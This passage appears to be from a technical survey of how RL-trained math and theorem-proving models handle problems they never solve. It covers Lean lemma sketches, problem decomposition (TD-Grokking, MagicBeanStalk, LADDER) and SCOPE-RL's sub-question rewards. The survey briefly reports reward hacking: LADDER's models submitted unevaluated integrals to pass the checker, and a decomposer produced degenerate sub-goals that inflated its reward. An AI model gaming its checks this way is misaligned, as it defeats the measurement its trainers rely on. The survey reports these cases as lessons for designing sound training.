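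The one exception, early in this stage, was a "consistency reward" that penalized a proof if it left out any of the planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues added it because the finished proofs often departed from the plan in the model's own reasoning. The reward depends on which `have` statements appear in the proof, so it rewards following the plan. They report that it made the proofs more accurate, especially on theorems that need many steps.

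DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also restricted the reinforcement learning stage to theorems that the model could already prove some of the time, so this stage did not have to deal with zero-reward problems. The lemmas had been used earlier, to provide solutions to hard theorems and a supply of easier ones. Within a single proof, credit assignment was as coarse as in any other training with an outcome reward.

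### What the pass rates show

Ren and colleagues tested the large model (671 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version on two collections. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, mostly from school competitions, and PutnamBench had 658 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These are the results when the models reason before they write the proof:

| Attempts per problem | MiniF2F, 671B | MiniF2F, 7B | PutnamBench, 671B |
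|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 58.6% | – |
| 32 | 82.4% | 75.6% | 22 solved |
| 128 | – | – | 33 solved |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 79.9% | 49 solved |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 82.0% | – |

The 88.9% on MiniF2F and the 49 problems solved on PutnamBench were records in April 2025, but the best systems now score far higher. On MiniF2F, increasing the attempts per problem from 32 to 8,192, a factor of 256, solved about 16 more problems. On PutnamBench, 32 times as many attempts more than doubled the number solved.

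It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the lemmas, because Ren and colleagues report no run that trains the same model without them. The nearest comparison is between the model's two modes, with and without written reasoning. On MiniF2F, the large model wrote about 6,750 tokens per attempt with reasoning and 760 without. It solved 82.4% of the problems with reasoning in 32 attempts each (about 216,000 tokens), compared with 76.7% without reasoning in 1,024 attempts each (about 780,000 tokens). The model therefore solved more problems with fewer tokens when it reasoned, but reasoning might help even if it contained no lemmas, and the reasoning mode also benefited from the worked examples and the reinforcement learning. On PutnamBench, the 7-billion-parameter model did better without reasoning, solving 23 problems compared with 11, with 1,024 attempts per problem in both modes.

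A second result is more encouraging about lemmas. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover, working through lemmas, solved 90.2% of MiniF2F's validation problems, almost as many as the finished large model (91.0%). These problems were part of the training curriculum, and the solutions accumulated over the whole run, so the score doesn't correspond to a fixed number of attempts. The result shows that good lemmas can help a small prover solve hard problems, but it doesn't measure whether they reduced the number of rollouts needed in training.

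### Lemmas at solving time

A system can also use lemmas when it solves a problem, without further training. A higher score then comes from better search, because the model hasn't changed.

Before lemma sketches, many provers searched over single tactics, the short commands that make up a Lean proof, because Lean can report what remains to be proved after each one. Among the results that Ren and colleagues collected, the best such system, BFS-Prover, reached 70.8% on MiniF2F with about 2.5 million tactic-level samples per problem. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 73.2% with 1,024 whole proofs per problem and no written reasoning. The models and their training differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking more often, but it does show that very frequent checks don't guarantee an efficient search. Tactic-level search is still in use. *Reap* (2026) describes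 a small model that runs up to 8,192 simulated continuations per search. Testing it on all of MiniF2F, with 32 searches per problem, takes about three hours on 32 GPUs and 800 processor cores.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, September 2025) works with whole lemmas and splits them repeatedly. It combines Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized prover with 32 billion parameters. The prover first gets four tries at the theorem. If all fail, the general model looks up related theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch. The prover gets four tries at each lemma in the sketch, and then the general model tries to write a short proof itself. Hilbert splits any lemma still unproved in the same way, up to five levels deep.

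Hilbert proved 99.2% of MiniF2F and 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. When Varambally and colleagues varied the depth of splitting, the MiniF2F score rose from 75% with no splitting to 98.4% with two levels. That comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because the 75% comes from only four attempts by the prover, whereas Hilbert made 939 model calls on average on problems that needed splitting. With 8,192 attempts, the same prover reaches 92.2% by itself, seven points below Hilbert's best score, and some of that gap must be due to Gemini.

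Hilbert's results depended heavily on the quality of the planner. With a weaker general model, gpt-oss-120b, as the planner, Hilbert solved 88 of 660 PutnamBench problems, or 13.3%. The prover alone, with a chance to correct its errors, had solved 13.4% of a slightly smaller set in 184 attempts. Both versions of Hilbert used the same recursion, so it seems to help little unless the lemmas are good.

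*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a general model alone. Its system, Delta Prover, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the error messages from Lean so that it can repair its proof, and splits the theorem if repair fails. With at most 16,384 calls per problem, Delta Prover reached 95.9% on MiniF2F, compared with 49.1% for independent attempts by the same model. This is a fairer comparison than Hilbert's, although it combines the effects of repair, library search and splitting.

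They tested splitting separately on one problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Repair alone failed after 1,024 calls. Delta Prover split the theorem into 83 sub-problems and needed about four calls for each, or 332 in total. In the formula n/p from the previous section, this corresponds to n = 83 and p = 1/4. The count leaves out the calls used to write the sketch, and one problem, chosen because earlier provers had failed on it, can't establish a typical reduction. Still, it is a direct example of sub-goals reducing the number of samples.

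ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improved both the model and the search. The trained prover sends Lean one lemma at a time and keeps the accepted ones in its working text. Its reinforcement learning gives +1 for a complete verified proof and −1 otherwise, so here too a lemma earns no reward on its own. During training, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

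After training, this prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, with up to eight runs per problem, each with eight attempts linked by summaries of what had failed. The previous version solved 331 with a far larger search that used 18 GPU-days per problem. Most of the improvement must come from the new prover and its training, because the search became smaller. The full system adds a model that writes informal proofs, a model that turns them into sketches, and recursive splitting. It solved 580 problems with a budget of 10 GPU-days each, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts at about $168 per problem. The additional 221 problems came from search, but it is unknown how many of them the prover could have solved with the same 10 GPU-days and no sketches.

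### False lemmas and useless lemmas

When Lean accepts a sketch, it confirms only that the theorem follows from the lemmas. In the example with two numbers, a model could propose the lemma a = b. The theorem follows from it, so the sketch would compile with a suitable last line, but the lemma is false for a = 0 and b = 2. The model could also propose the theorem itself as the only lemma, and that sketch would compile without making any progress.

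Some lemmas are true on paper but false in Lean, because Lean gives every operation a value even where mathematicians leave it undefined. For example, 1/0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives a list of such cases to the model that judges its lemmas.

A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether a lemma is false or just hard. Hilbert runs the prover first, because this takes little compute and a proof settles the question. If four attempts fail, Hilbert uses the general model to assess whether the lemma is true and properly stated. If the model finds a problem, Hilbert rewrites the sketch with the reason included as input. Delta Prover gives the model a list of the unsolved sub-problems and prompts it for a new sketch, without this assessment.

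A more reliable method is to prove that the lemma is false, since Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. The prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 tries to prove or disprove each open lemma, and if it disproves one, the system revises the sketch. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds its system around this method. The system writes a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas that shows which ones each proof may use, and works on the lemmas in parallel. When a proof attempt fails, the system diagnoses whether the statement is wrong or the proof is too hard. It repairs or drops a wrong statement, and adds smaller intermediate lemmas when a proof is too hard. It then rewrites the whole graph but keeps the lemmas that are already proved.

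Goedel-Architect solved 200 of 672 PutnamBench problems with its first blueprint. After up to 16 revisions it had solved 508, at an average cost of $0.44 per problem. The first blueprint was therefore inadequate for most of the problems the system eventually solved. But each revision also gave the prover more attempts, and extra sampling on the old blueprints would probably have produced part of the increase.

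Useless lemmas are harder to detect because uselessness has no formal definition. In *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews each new sketch after Lean has accepted it. It judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the original goal and likely to lead to a proof. If not, LEAP backtracks and tries another plan. Kung and colleagues warn that without this filter, the system can keep expanding weak plans that Lean accepts.

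Seed-Prover 1.5 applies a similar judgement in training. The model that writes sketches receives +1 if a sketch has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model scores its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it receives −1. Even one lemma that appears to be false results in −1. This rewards good sub-goals, but only part of the reward comes from an exact checker. The rest comes from a learned judge, the kind of reward that DeepSeek-R1 had dropped because models learned to exploit it.

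Requiring three lemmas encourages splitting, which is not always desirable. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *LEVER* that their model split even simple problems too much. Their system uses a language model to estimate how much work each open goal will take to prove, and requires a direct proof when the estimate is low. It can also reject a plan before working on any of its lemmas if they look like more work than the goal itself.

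Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, studied when to abandon a plan. They used the record of failed attempts to predict whether another attempt would succeed and what it would cost. Based on these predictions, their system either continues or starts again with new lemmas. On part of PutnamBench, this reduced the cost by 28.9% on average compared with a fixed number of steps, with no loss in performance.

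### Do the strongest provers of 2026 still need a plan?

By 2026, the search budget had become as important as the model in comparing provers. Aleph Prover, a commercial system from Logical Intelligence, solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400, according to a January leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the system had solved all 672 problems by August, with about 18 lemmas per proof.

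Such results do not show that a system needs to plan its lemmas in advance. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this planning is necessary, using a deliberately simple program of the same name. The model edits one Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals. If a submitted proof fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues. It can write lemmas, but the program does not require a sketch, a graph or a recursive search. With the same model as Goedel-Architect, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems. Goedel-Architect had solved 597 with the help of informal proofs, at a higher cost.

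| System | Source | PutnamBench | Search budget or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Ren and colleagues | 49 of 658 | 1,024 attempts |
| Hilbert | Varambally and colleagues | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | *Seed-Prover 1.5* | 580 of 660 | 10 GPU-days |
| Goedel-Architect | Chung and colleagues | 508 of 672 | $0.44 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | Chung and colleagues | 597 of 672 | $1.47 |
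| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Moalla and colleagues | 598 of 672 | $1.08 |
| Aleph Prover | Logical Intelligence | 672 of 672 | $73.98 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | Moalla and colleagues | 672 of 672 | $17.86 |

The last row includes repeated attempts at two problems that h1 failed to solve the first time. The rows use different models, and an attempt can be anything from one short proof to hours of work, so only the comparison between Goedel-Architect and h1 on DeepSeek V4 Flash is much use for judging the search method itself.

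The results on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of them in 128 one-shot attempts. LEAP, which uses a structured plan, solved all 12 with the same model, but so did h1, for about $7 per problem. Working on a proof step by step with feedback from Lean was apparently essential, while LEAP's fixed scheme for dividing the proof added little that the model could not do on its own.

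Jain and colleagues found a clearer advantage for explicit lemmas. They gave LEVER and a strong single-conversation agent the same model and a budget of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.95, while the agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. LEVER wrote more text, about 620,000 tokens per problem compared with the agent's 360,000, but cost less because it read 17.9 million tokens per problem compared with 42 million. The agent reread the whole history at every turn, whereas LEVER worked on each lemma in a separate short conversation.

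These findings can be reconciled, because LEVER's competitor carried one long conversation, whereas h1 regularly replaces its history with a summary. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 solved 72 of 100 PutnamBench problems when it summarized every ten turns, but only 60 when it waited up to 200 turns. Lemmas and summaries both keep the working text short. Neither paper compares LEVER with h1 directly, so explicit lemmas may still have a further advantage.

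The more elaborate systems did better on some problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that develops many proof sketches in parallel, proved the open problem Erdős 125, while all 16 of h1's attempts timed out in Lean. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, MerLean-Prover solved ten and h1 solved nine with the same model. MerLean-Prover cost about $118 per solved theorem and h1 cost $44. With a newer model, h1 solved 13.

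Software verification has followed a similar path. VerMCTS (2024) had a language model write programs in Dafny and Coq, two languages for verified software. It ran the verifier on unfinished programs and used tree search to avoid extending ones that had already failed. The creators of VeriContest, a program verification benchmark, later found that writing proofs was the main obstacle for leading models. By October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had reported Lean proofs for every theorem in the benchmark. AI agents wrote the proofs using Lean's feedback. The median time was three minutes, and each proof cost about a dollar.

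Very large proofs still need to be divided up. AxiomProver's solution to a single 2025 Putnam problem has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, and that is small enough for one file. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that h1 is limited to one file, while larger projects need many files and agents that share intermediate results. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in this way for its Navier–Stokes proof. At that scale, a verified lemma also lets other agents build on it without rechecking its proof.

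## Hard problems split into a tree of smaller ones (TD-Grokking)

Most mathematics problems have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, but it can't check whether a lemma in ordinary English is true. Training a model on a smaller problem therefore requires a known answer as well as a question. *TD-Grokking* (Xi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits each zero-reward problem into separate questions with short, checkable answers. "TD" stands for training-time decomposition, because the splitting happens only during training and the finished model has to solve problems whole. Each sub-problem has its own rollouts and reward, whereas in SCOPE-RL the model answers the sub-questions within one attempt.

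### From an unsolved problem to solvable ones

The method samples K rollouts of each problem and selects the problems where every rollout fails, so the selection depends on K. With K = 64, *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed every attempt on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, or about 7%.

Some problems seem unsolvable only because the model had too few attempts. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) resampled about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight. Without any further training, the model solved 9.5% of them at least once. A method that claims to recover unsolved problems has to do better than that. Other failures occur because the model reaches the length limit before finishing its answer. On a set of fairly hard problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share with no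 success from 33.1% to 10.6%. The problems that became solvable at the higher limit did not need to be split.

For each selected problem, TD-Grokking obtains a solution guide, which is either a known solution or one that a model writes to match the known answer. It then cuts the guide into segments, extracts what each segment requires, and rewrites that requirement as a self-contained question. Here is a made-up example:

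> How many integers n from 1 to 840 make n² − 1 divisible by 840?

The answer is 32. It is easy to spot n = 1 and n = 839, and 29 also works because 29² is 841. Suppose the model fails all eight attempts. The guide might go:

1. 840 = 8 × 105, and 8 and 105 have no common factor, so n² − 1 must be divisible by both.
2. It is divisible by 8 when n is odd, which covers four of the eight possible remainders.
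3. It is divisible by 105 for eight of the 105 possible remainders.
4. Each pair of remainders belongs to exactly one n from 1 to 840, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 solutions.

The segments could lead to these sub-problems, with invented success counts:

| Sub-problem | Answer | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A. How many integers n from 1 to 8 make n² − 1 divisible by 8? | 4 | 7 |
| B. How many integers n from 1 to 105 make n² − 1 divisible by 105? | 8 | 0 |
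| C. A number from 1 to 60 must leave one of three given remainders when divided by 4, and one of five given remainders when divided by 15. How many numbers qualify? | 15 | 5 |

Sub-problem C tests the last step of the guide with different numbers, so its answer doesn't reveal the answer to the original problem. Validation has to catch drafts such as "How many of these also work for 105?", where "these" is unclear without the guide. It also has to catch wrong reference answers. If the stated answer to B were 4, every correct rollout would get a reward of 0, and training would reinforce any rollout that made the same mistake.

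Since the model never solves B, the method splits it again. One new question is to find the integers from 1 to 7 that make n² − 1 divisible by 7 (there are two), and the other is to do the same for 15 (there are four: 1, 4, 11 and 14). The question about 15 isolates the fact the model was probably missing, that a product of two primes allows more than the two obvious remainders. If the model sometimes solves both, the method stops splitting.

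### Training from the leaves upward

The leaves of this tree are A, C and the two questions about 7 and 15, which the model already solves some of the time. After GRPO trains it on these, the model should start to solve B occasionally, and then the original problem.

The saving is less certain than in the theoretical tree or in Lean, where the system stores each solved piece and never has to solve it again. Here the model must eventually solve the whole problem in one attempt, without seeing the earlier answers, so practice on the parts helps only if it carries over to the whole. In the earlier ten-step chain, suppose practice raises the success rate of every step from 50% to 80% and the full gain carries over. Full attempts then succeed 10.7% of the time instead of once in 1,024, and about 60% of groups of eight attempts contain a signal instead of 0.8%. If the model learns the steps but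 doesn't recognise when to use them, its success rate on the original problem stays at zero.

A study of zero rewards on graph-search puzzles found that easier problems can get learning started without being parts of the hard one.

### What the scores show

Xi and colleagues report that TD-Grokking outperformed GRPO and all their other baselines on mathematical and medical tasks. The model averaged 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 40.4% on AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each test's 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a lead of a few points on either test would equal one or two questions.

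The scores are unremarkable for a small model. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the released version of Qwen3-1.7B reaches 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 36.8% on AIME 2025 when it reasons before answering, though the test settings differ, so the comparison is rough. TD-Grokking also scored low on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, where it reached 31.3%, not far above guessing.

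A win over GRPO is also weak evidence that the tree structure helps, because a single layer of easier, related questions could have produced the whole gain. Comparing full trees with trees that stop after the first split would test this. The scores also measure final accuracy, so they don't show how many rollouts the sub-problems saved after subtracting those used to sort problems by whether the model can solve them. Even the made-up example needs 48 attempts for this sorting, eight for each of its six problems.

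### Where the information comes from

The guide contains a route to the answer, which none of the model's own attempts produced. The model never sees the guide, but the sub-problems contain some of its information. The question about 15 exists only because whoever wrote the guide knew how to break up 105. Part of the gain may therefore come from the knowledge of the person or stronger model that wrote the guide. A comparison with plain GRPO can't separate this from the benefit of splitting, because plain GRPO doesn't use a guide.

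Lu and colleagues tested how much a single sub-problem can help. For each of 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had always failed, a stronger model wrote one simpler problem with a worked solution. The researchers added this example to the prompt and checked that it didn't reveal the solution to the original problem. With the example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. Based on the earlier figure, resampling accounts for only about a tenth of the problems. The experiment involved no training, so the improvement came from the stronger model's example.

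They also ran a training experiment that comes closer to isolating the tree. MagicBeanStalk splits a hard problem into at most three sub-problems, and splits those again, up to three levels deep. It keeps a split only if seeing the solved sub-problems helps some model with the parent. It then writes harder versions of the leaves and combines them, level by level, into new problems of full size. The target model trains on these new problems and not on the leaves. The comparison method gives the same stronger models the same hard problems and solutions, and simply prompts them for variations. After one pass over equal amounts of data, the average scores on four competition sets were:

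| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original problems | 65.3 |
| Direct variations | 63.9 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.2 |

Access to stronger models was not enough, since training on direct variations did no better than training on the original problems. MagicBeanStalk's five-point lead over direct variations must come from how it builds its problems, although it also makes many more calls to the stronger models. The lead nearly vanished in a separate comparison on the original unsolved problems, where models trained on MagicBeanStalk problems solved 25.0% at least once, compared with 23.2% for models trained on direct variations and 9.5% for the untrained model.

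In the full-scale tests, MagicBeanStalk raised gpt-oss-120b's score on eight sets of mathematics problems from 61.2% to 69.8%, but training it on existing problems selected for suitable difficulty raised it to 67.0%. Those tests limited answers to 16,000 tokens, the same limit as in training. At 32,000 tokens, the gain over the original model shrank to 1.5 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from finishing sooner. On 47 especially hard problems, though, the model still improved from 16.2% to 27.1% at the longer limit, so finishing sooner doesn't explain all of the improvement.

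Anyone with a stronger model can take the simpler option of training the small model to imitate it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. Imitation, in which the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Imitation also slightly raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning did not. A decomposition method that depends on a stronger model should therefore have to beat imitation as well as GRPO. Decomposition is easier to justify when no stronger model exists and the guide comes from a human solution.

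### Easier problems without a guide: LADDER

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) removed the outside help. The model writes easier variants of the problems it has to learn, then easier variants of those, down to three levels, and trains on the whole collection with GRPO. It can do this without a guide because the problems are integrals, and a program can check a solution without a reference answer. The checker picks five random points, integrates the function numerically over a short interval at each one, and accepts the proposed formula if it agrees to within 1%.

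With this method, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, improved from 1% to 82% on undergraduate-level integrals without help from a stronger model or human solutions. This is good evidence that a model can learn a great deal from easier problems alone. But integration is unusually well suited to the method, because a few techniques cover many of the problems and the checker can grade any integral the model generates. If a model generates an easier variant of a competition problem like the one about 840, the variant has no known answer to grade against.

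The variants also differ from sub-goals, because solving an easier integral need not bring one any closer to the original. They need not be easier, either. Simonds and Yoshiyama give this chain as an example:

(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

The first denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original function simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), the same as the supposedly easier function two levels down. The function between them is much harder to integrate, and its integral contains both logarithms and arctangents. About 8% of the variants in the Llama experiments were effectively unsolvable, and many others were harder than their parents. These earned no reward and so did no direct damage, but generating and checking them used compute.

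When the prompt only asked for easier versions, the model repeated itself. Simonds and Yoshiyama therefore had it list ways to change an integral, then suggested three to five of them at a time and requested variants in batches of ten. They also had to close loopholes in the checker. Early models learned to submit the integral unevaluated, which passed the numerical check because it has the same value as the solution.

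LADDER can also run on a single test question. The model writes variants of that question, trains on them, answers the original question, and then returns to its previous weights. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 73% to 90% on the qualifying exam of MIT's integration contest. However, each question needs its own variants and training run, so the computation is no longer shared across questions.

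### Fitting the sub-goals to the solver

A sound decomposition can still be useless to a particular model. In the made-up example, a mathematician would consider B a good step, but the model fails it every time. TD-Grokking detects this by sampling and splits B again. One could instead train the system that writes the sub-goals to propose ones the model can handle.

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) does this for short programs that transform lists of numbers. One task turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. A model called the decomposer proposes an intermediate list, and a second model, the solver, writes the one line of code that should produce it. A good first sub-goal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], which the solver reaches by subtracting 2 from each number. The list [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches that sub-goal in three of five places, so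 it counts as nearly correct when a decomposer is trained to imitate reference sub-goals. But no available operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

Their decomposer still learns from reference sub-goals, but it also receives a reward that rises with the probability the solver assigns to the correct line of code after seeing the sub-goal. The solver's weights stay fixed. At each step, training compares a sampled sub-goal with the decomposer's most likely one and reinforces whichever helps the solver more. This gives a graded signal even when the solver gets the line wrong, but it requires a reference program for every task.

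On DeepCoder, a collection of list tasks, the reward raised the share of solved tasks from 66.5% to 73.6%. Only 31.7% of the sub-goals exactly matched the reference, compared with 79.2% for imitation alone, yet the solver wrote the correct line more often (87.2% of the time against 73.0%). The reward made no difference on string tasks where the order of the steps is fixed, as expected if the benefit comes from choosing among decompositions. With a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the reward led to 69 solved tasks out of 200, compared with 61 for the same amount of extra imitation, but this is a small difference from a single training run.

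Reference sub-goals work well when they are correct. Given the correct ones, the solver solved 94.7% of the DeepCoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. Imitation falls short because the decomposer makes mistakes when it copies them, whereas the solver's reward steers the decomposer towards mistakes that do less harm.

Without the reference examples, the share of matching sub-goals fell to 2–9% on the training tasks, while the reward kept rising. The decomposer had learned to produce degenerate sub-goals from which the solver could still recover more than half of the correct lines on familiar tasks. The system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. Solver success is therefore unsafe as the only reward for a system that writes sub-problems. In a method like TD-Grokking, a splitter trained this way could score well by writing trivial questions, or questions that contain their own answers.

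### Who writes the sub-problems, and at what cost

Using the solver's reward made the decomposer's training only about 30% longer, but it fits the decomposer to one solver. Zenkner and colleagues note that the decomposer needs retraining when the solver changes. During reinforcement learning the solver changes with every update, so a split that suits the model at the start may be finer than necessary later. Different models also find different problems hard. When Lu and colleagues replaced one target model with another, 32.3% of their problems moved between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Even so, problems that MagicBeanStalk had written for gpt-oss-120b raised DeepSeek v4 Flash from 72.4% to 77.9% with no adjustment, so the work of writing them can benefit more than one model.

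Building a MagicBeanStalk tree can take a lot of compute. A full tree has up to 39 sub-problems below the original, each needing a checked solution, and the system may try ten times to combine one set of sub-problems into a new parent. It uses five large models, and Lu and colleagues did not try to reduce the compute. The results still contain errors. In a sample of 150 finished mathematics problems, three other models unanimously rejected 8% of the reference answers. They may have been wrong about some of these, but a local verifier built on a generated answer is clearly less reliable than Lean.

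For a strong model, problems it always solves may be a larger source of waste than problems it always fails. In the collection of 78,000 problems that Lu and colleagues started from, gpt-oss-120b solved about 81% on all eight attempts and failed only 6.3% on all eight. Neither kind produces an update. Dropping the easy problems doesn't require writing new ones, so it makes sense to do that first and save decomposition for the hard problems that remain.

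In simulated environments, there is an easier way to guarantee that sub-goals are achievable. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains a proposer that explores the environment and records sub-tasks as it completes them, along with the resulting change of state. A program can then check whether another model produces the same change. The proposer has already completed every sub-task, so all of them are known to be achievable, which isn't guaranteed for LADDER's variants or unproved lemmas. But the proposer can only record what it can do itself. It also earns a bonus for each recorded sub-task, so the system has to discount near-duplicates, which are sub-tasks with the same change of state and similar descriptions.

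## Sub-questions with hidden answers (SCOPE-RL)

SCOPE-RL, a training method from July 2026, keeps the parts of a problem together in one rollout, unlike TD-Grokking. The prompt lists the sub-questions in order, followed by the original problem, and the model answers all of them. A checker compares the model's sub-answers with the correct ones, which are hidden from the model. The model can see a route to the solution, but it has to work out every result along the way.

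### When a problem gets sub-questions

SCOPE-RL uses sub-questions in the first of its two stages. In that stage, the trainer samples eight rollouts of each problem without the sub-questions, using an ordinary outcome reward. If at least four succeed, those rollouts go into the GRPO update. Otherwise, the trainer discards them and samples eight new rollouts with the sub-questions in the prompt. A problem therefore loses its sub-questions once the model can solve it about half the time without them.

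A teacher model writes the sub-questions before training starts, using the problem and its final answer. Each sub-answer must be a single value, an interval, a finite set or an algebraic expression, so that a program can check it. Later questions should use earlier results, and the last one must differ from the original problem. For the earlier problem about 840, whose answer is 32, a made-up chain could be:

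1. How many integers n from 1 to 3 make n² − 1 divisible by 3?
2. Using this, how many from 1 to 15 make it divisible by 15?
3. Using this, how many from 1 to 105 make it divisible by 105?
4. Using this, how many odd integers from 1 to 210 make it divisible by 105?

The checker holds the answers 2, 4, 8 and 8. If m is the number of sub-questions and L is the number answered correctly before the first error, the reward is

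R = β · L/m + (1 − β) · F

where F is 1 if every sub-answer and the main answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. The constant β is the share of the reward that goes to the sub-questions. With β = 0.5 and four sub-questions, the formula gives:

| Sub-answers | Main answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First two right, third wrong | Right or wrong | 0.25 |
| First wrong, the rest right | Right or wrong | 0 |
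| All four right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| All four right | Right | 1 |

Suppose all eight rollouts get the main problem wrong, even with the sub-questions, and that they have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 correct sub-answers before their first error. An outcome reward would give no update, but the formula gives rewards from 0 to 0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.22, −0.41, +0.41 and +2.04 for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 4.

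SCOPE-RL leaves the GRPO update unchanged, so the best rollout gets an advantage of +2.04 on every token, including those of its wrong final answer. SCRL, a closely related method introduced in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), assigns credit more precisely. It compares the rollouts separately on each sub-question and applies the resulting advantage only to the tokens that answer that sub-question. In the same group of eight, the best rollout's answer to question 4 would get +2.65, and its wrong final answer would get zero.

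### Why credit stops at the first error

When each question uses the previous result, a correct answer after a wrong one may be a guess, or the later question may be easy to answer without the earlier ones. Such answers earn no credit, because otherwise the model could collect rewards without learning to make progress from the beginning. The main answer likewise earns nothing unless all the sub-answers are right. This reduces the reward for lucky guesses and for the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues described.

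In SCOPE-RL's tests, average accuracy was 65.86% when credit stopped at the first error and 60.19% when each correct sub-answer earned credit independently. Jiang and colleagues use the same stopping rule and found a smaller gain, from 41.9% without it to 44.2% with it. SGVR, the geometry method in the next section, averages over sub-goals without this rule.

However, a correct solution by another route can lose most of its reward. In the example, a model could split 840 into 8, 3, 5 and 7, count 4, 2, 2 and 2 suitable remainders, and multiply them to get 32. This solution doesn't need question 4, but if the model answers 16 there because it mistakenly counts even numbers too, it earns 0.375 for the first three answers and nothing for the correct 32. If it gets question 1 wrong instead, it earns zero, the same as a rollout that got everything wrong. The update may then make a correct method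 less likely. In attempts without sub-questions, any route to the right answer earns the full reward, but these attempts enter the update only when at least half of them succeed.

This matters more if good solutions often take different routes. Lu and colleagues compared different strong models' solutions to 43 hard problems and found that the plans were the same or compatible in 90.7% of cases. That suggests a single chain suits most problems, although two solutions can share a plan and still compute different intermediate numbers.

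*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides a second estimate, from engineering problems. It generated each problem together with every intermediate quantity in a reference solution, and measured how many of these quantities appeared in each model's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% on final answers but stated only 92.2% of the intermediate quantities. Some of the missing quantities belonged to steps that a valid solution can skip, but the measure still counts them as missing. Omissions should be rarer in SCOPE-RL, because it asks for each intermediate result explicitly. But an early omission lowers the score more in SCOPE-RL, because it cancels all later credit.

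A grader could instead recognise equivalent progress. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent checkpoints and award points for them. This is fairer to unusual solutions, but a language model has to judge the equivalence, whereas SCOPE-RL's checker only compares answers.

A wrong reference answer has the same effect as an unexpected route. SCOPE-RL's teacher receives the final answer but no worked solution, so it must derive the intermediate results itself. If 3% of its sub-answers were wrong, independently of each other, about 11% of four-question chains would contain an error, and no correct rollout could earn full marks on those chains. Two annotators examined 200 chains and judged that every later question depended on an earlier result. This supports the order of the questions, but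 the annotators were not judging whether the reference sub-answers were correct.

### What the accuracy scores show

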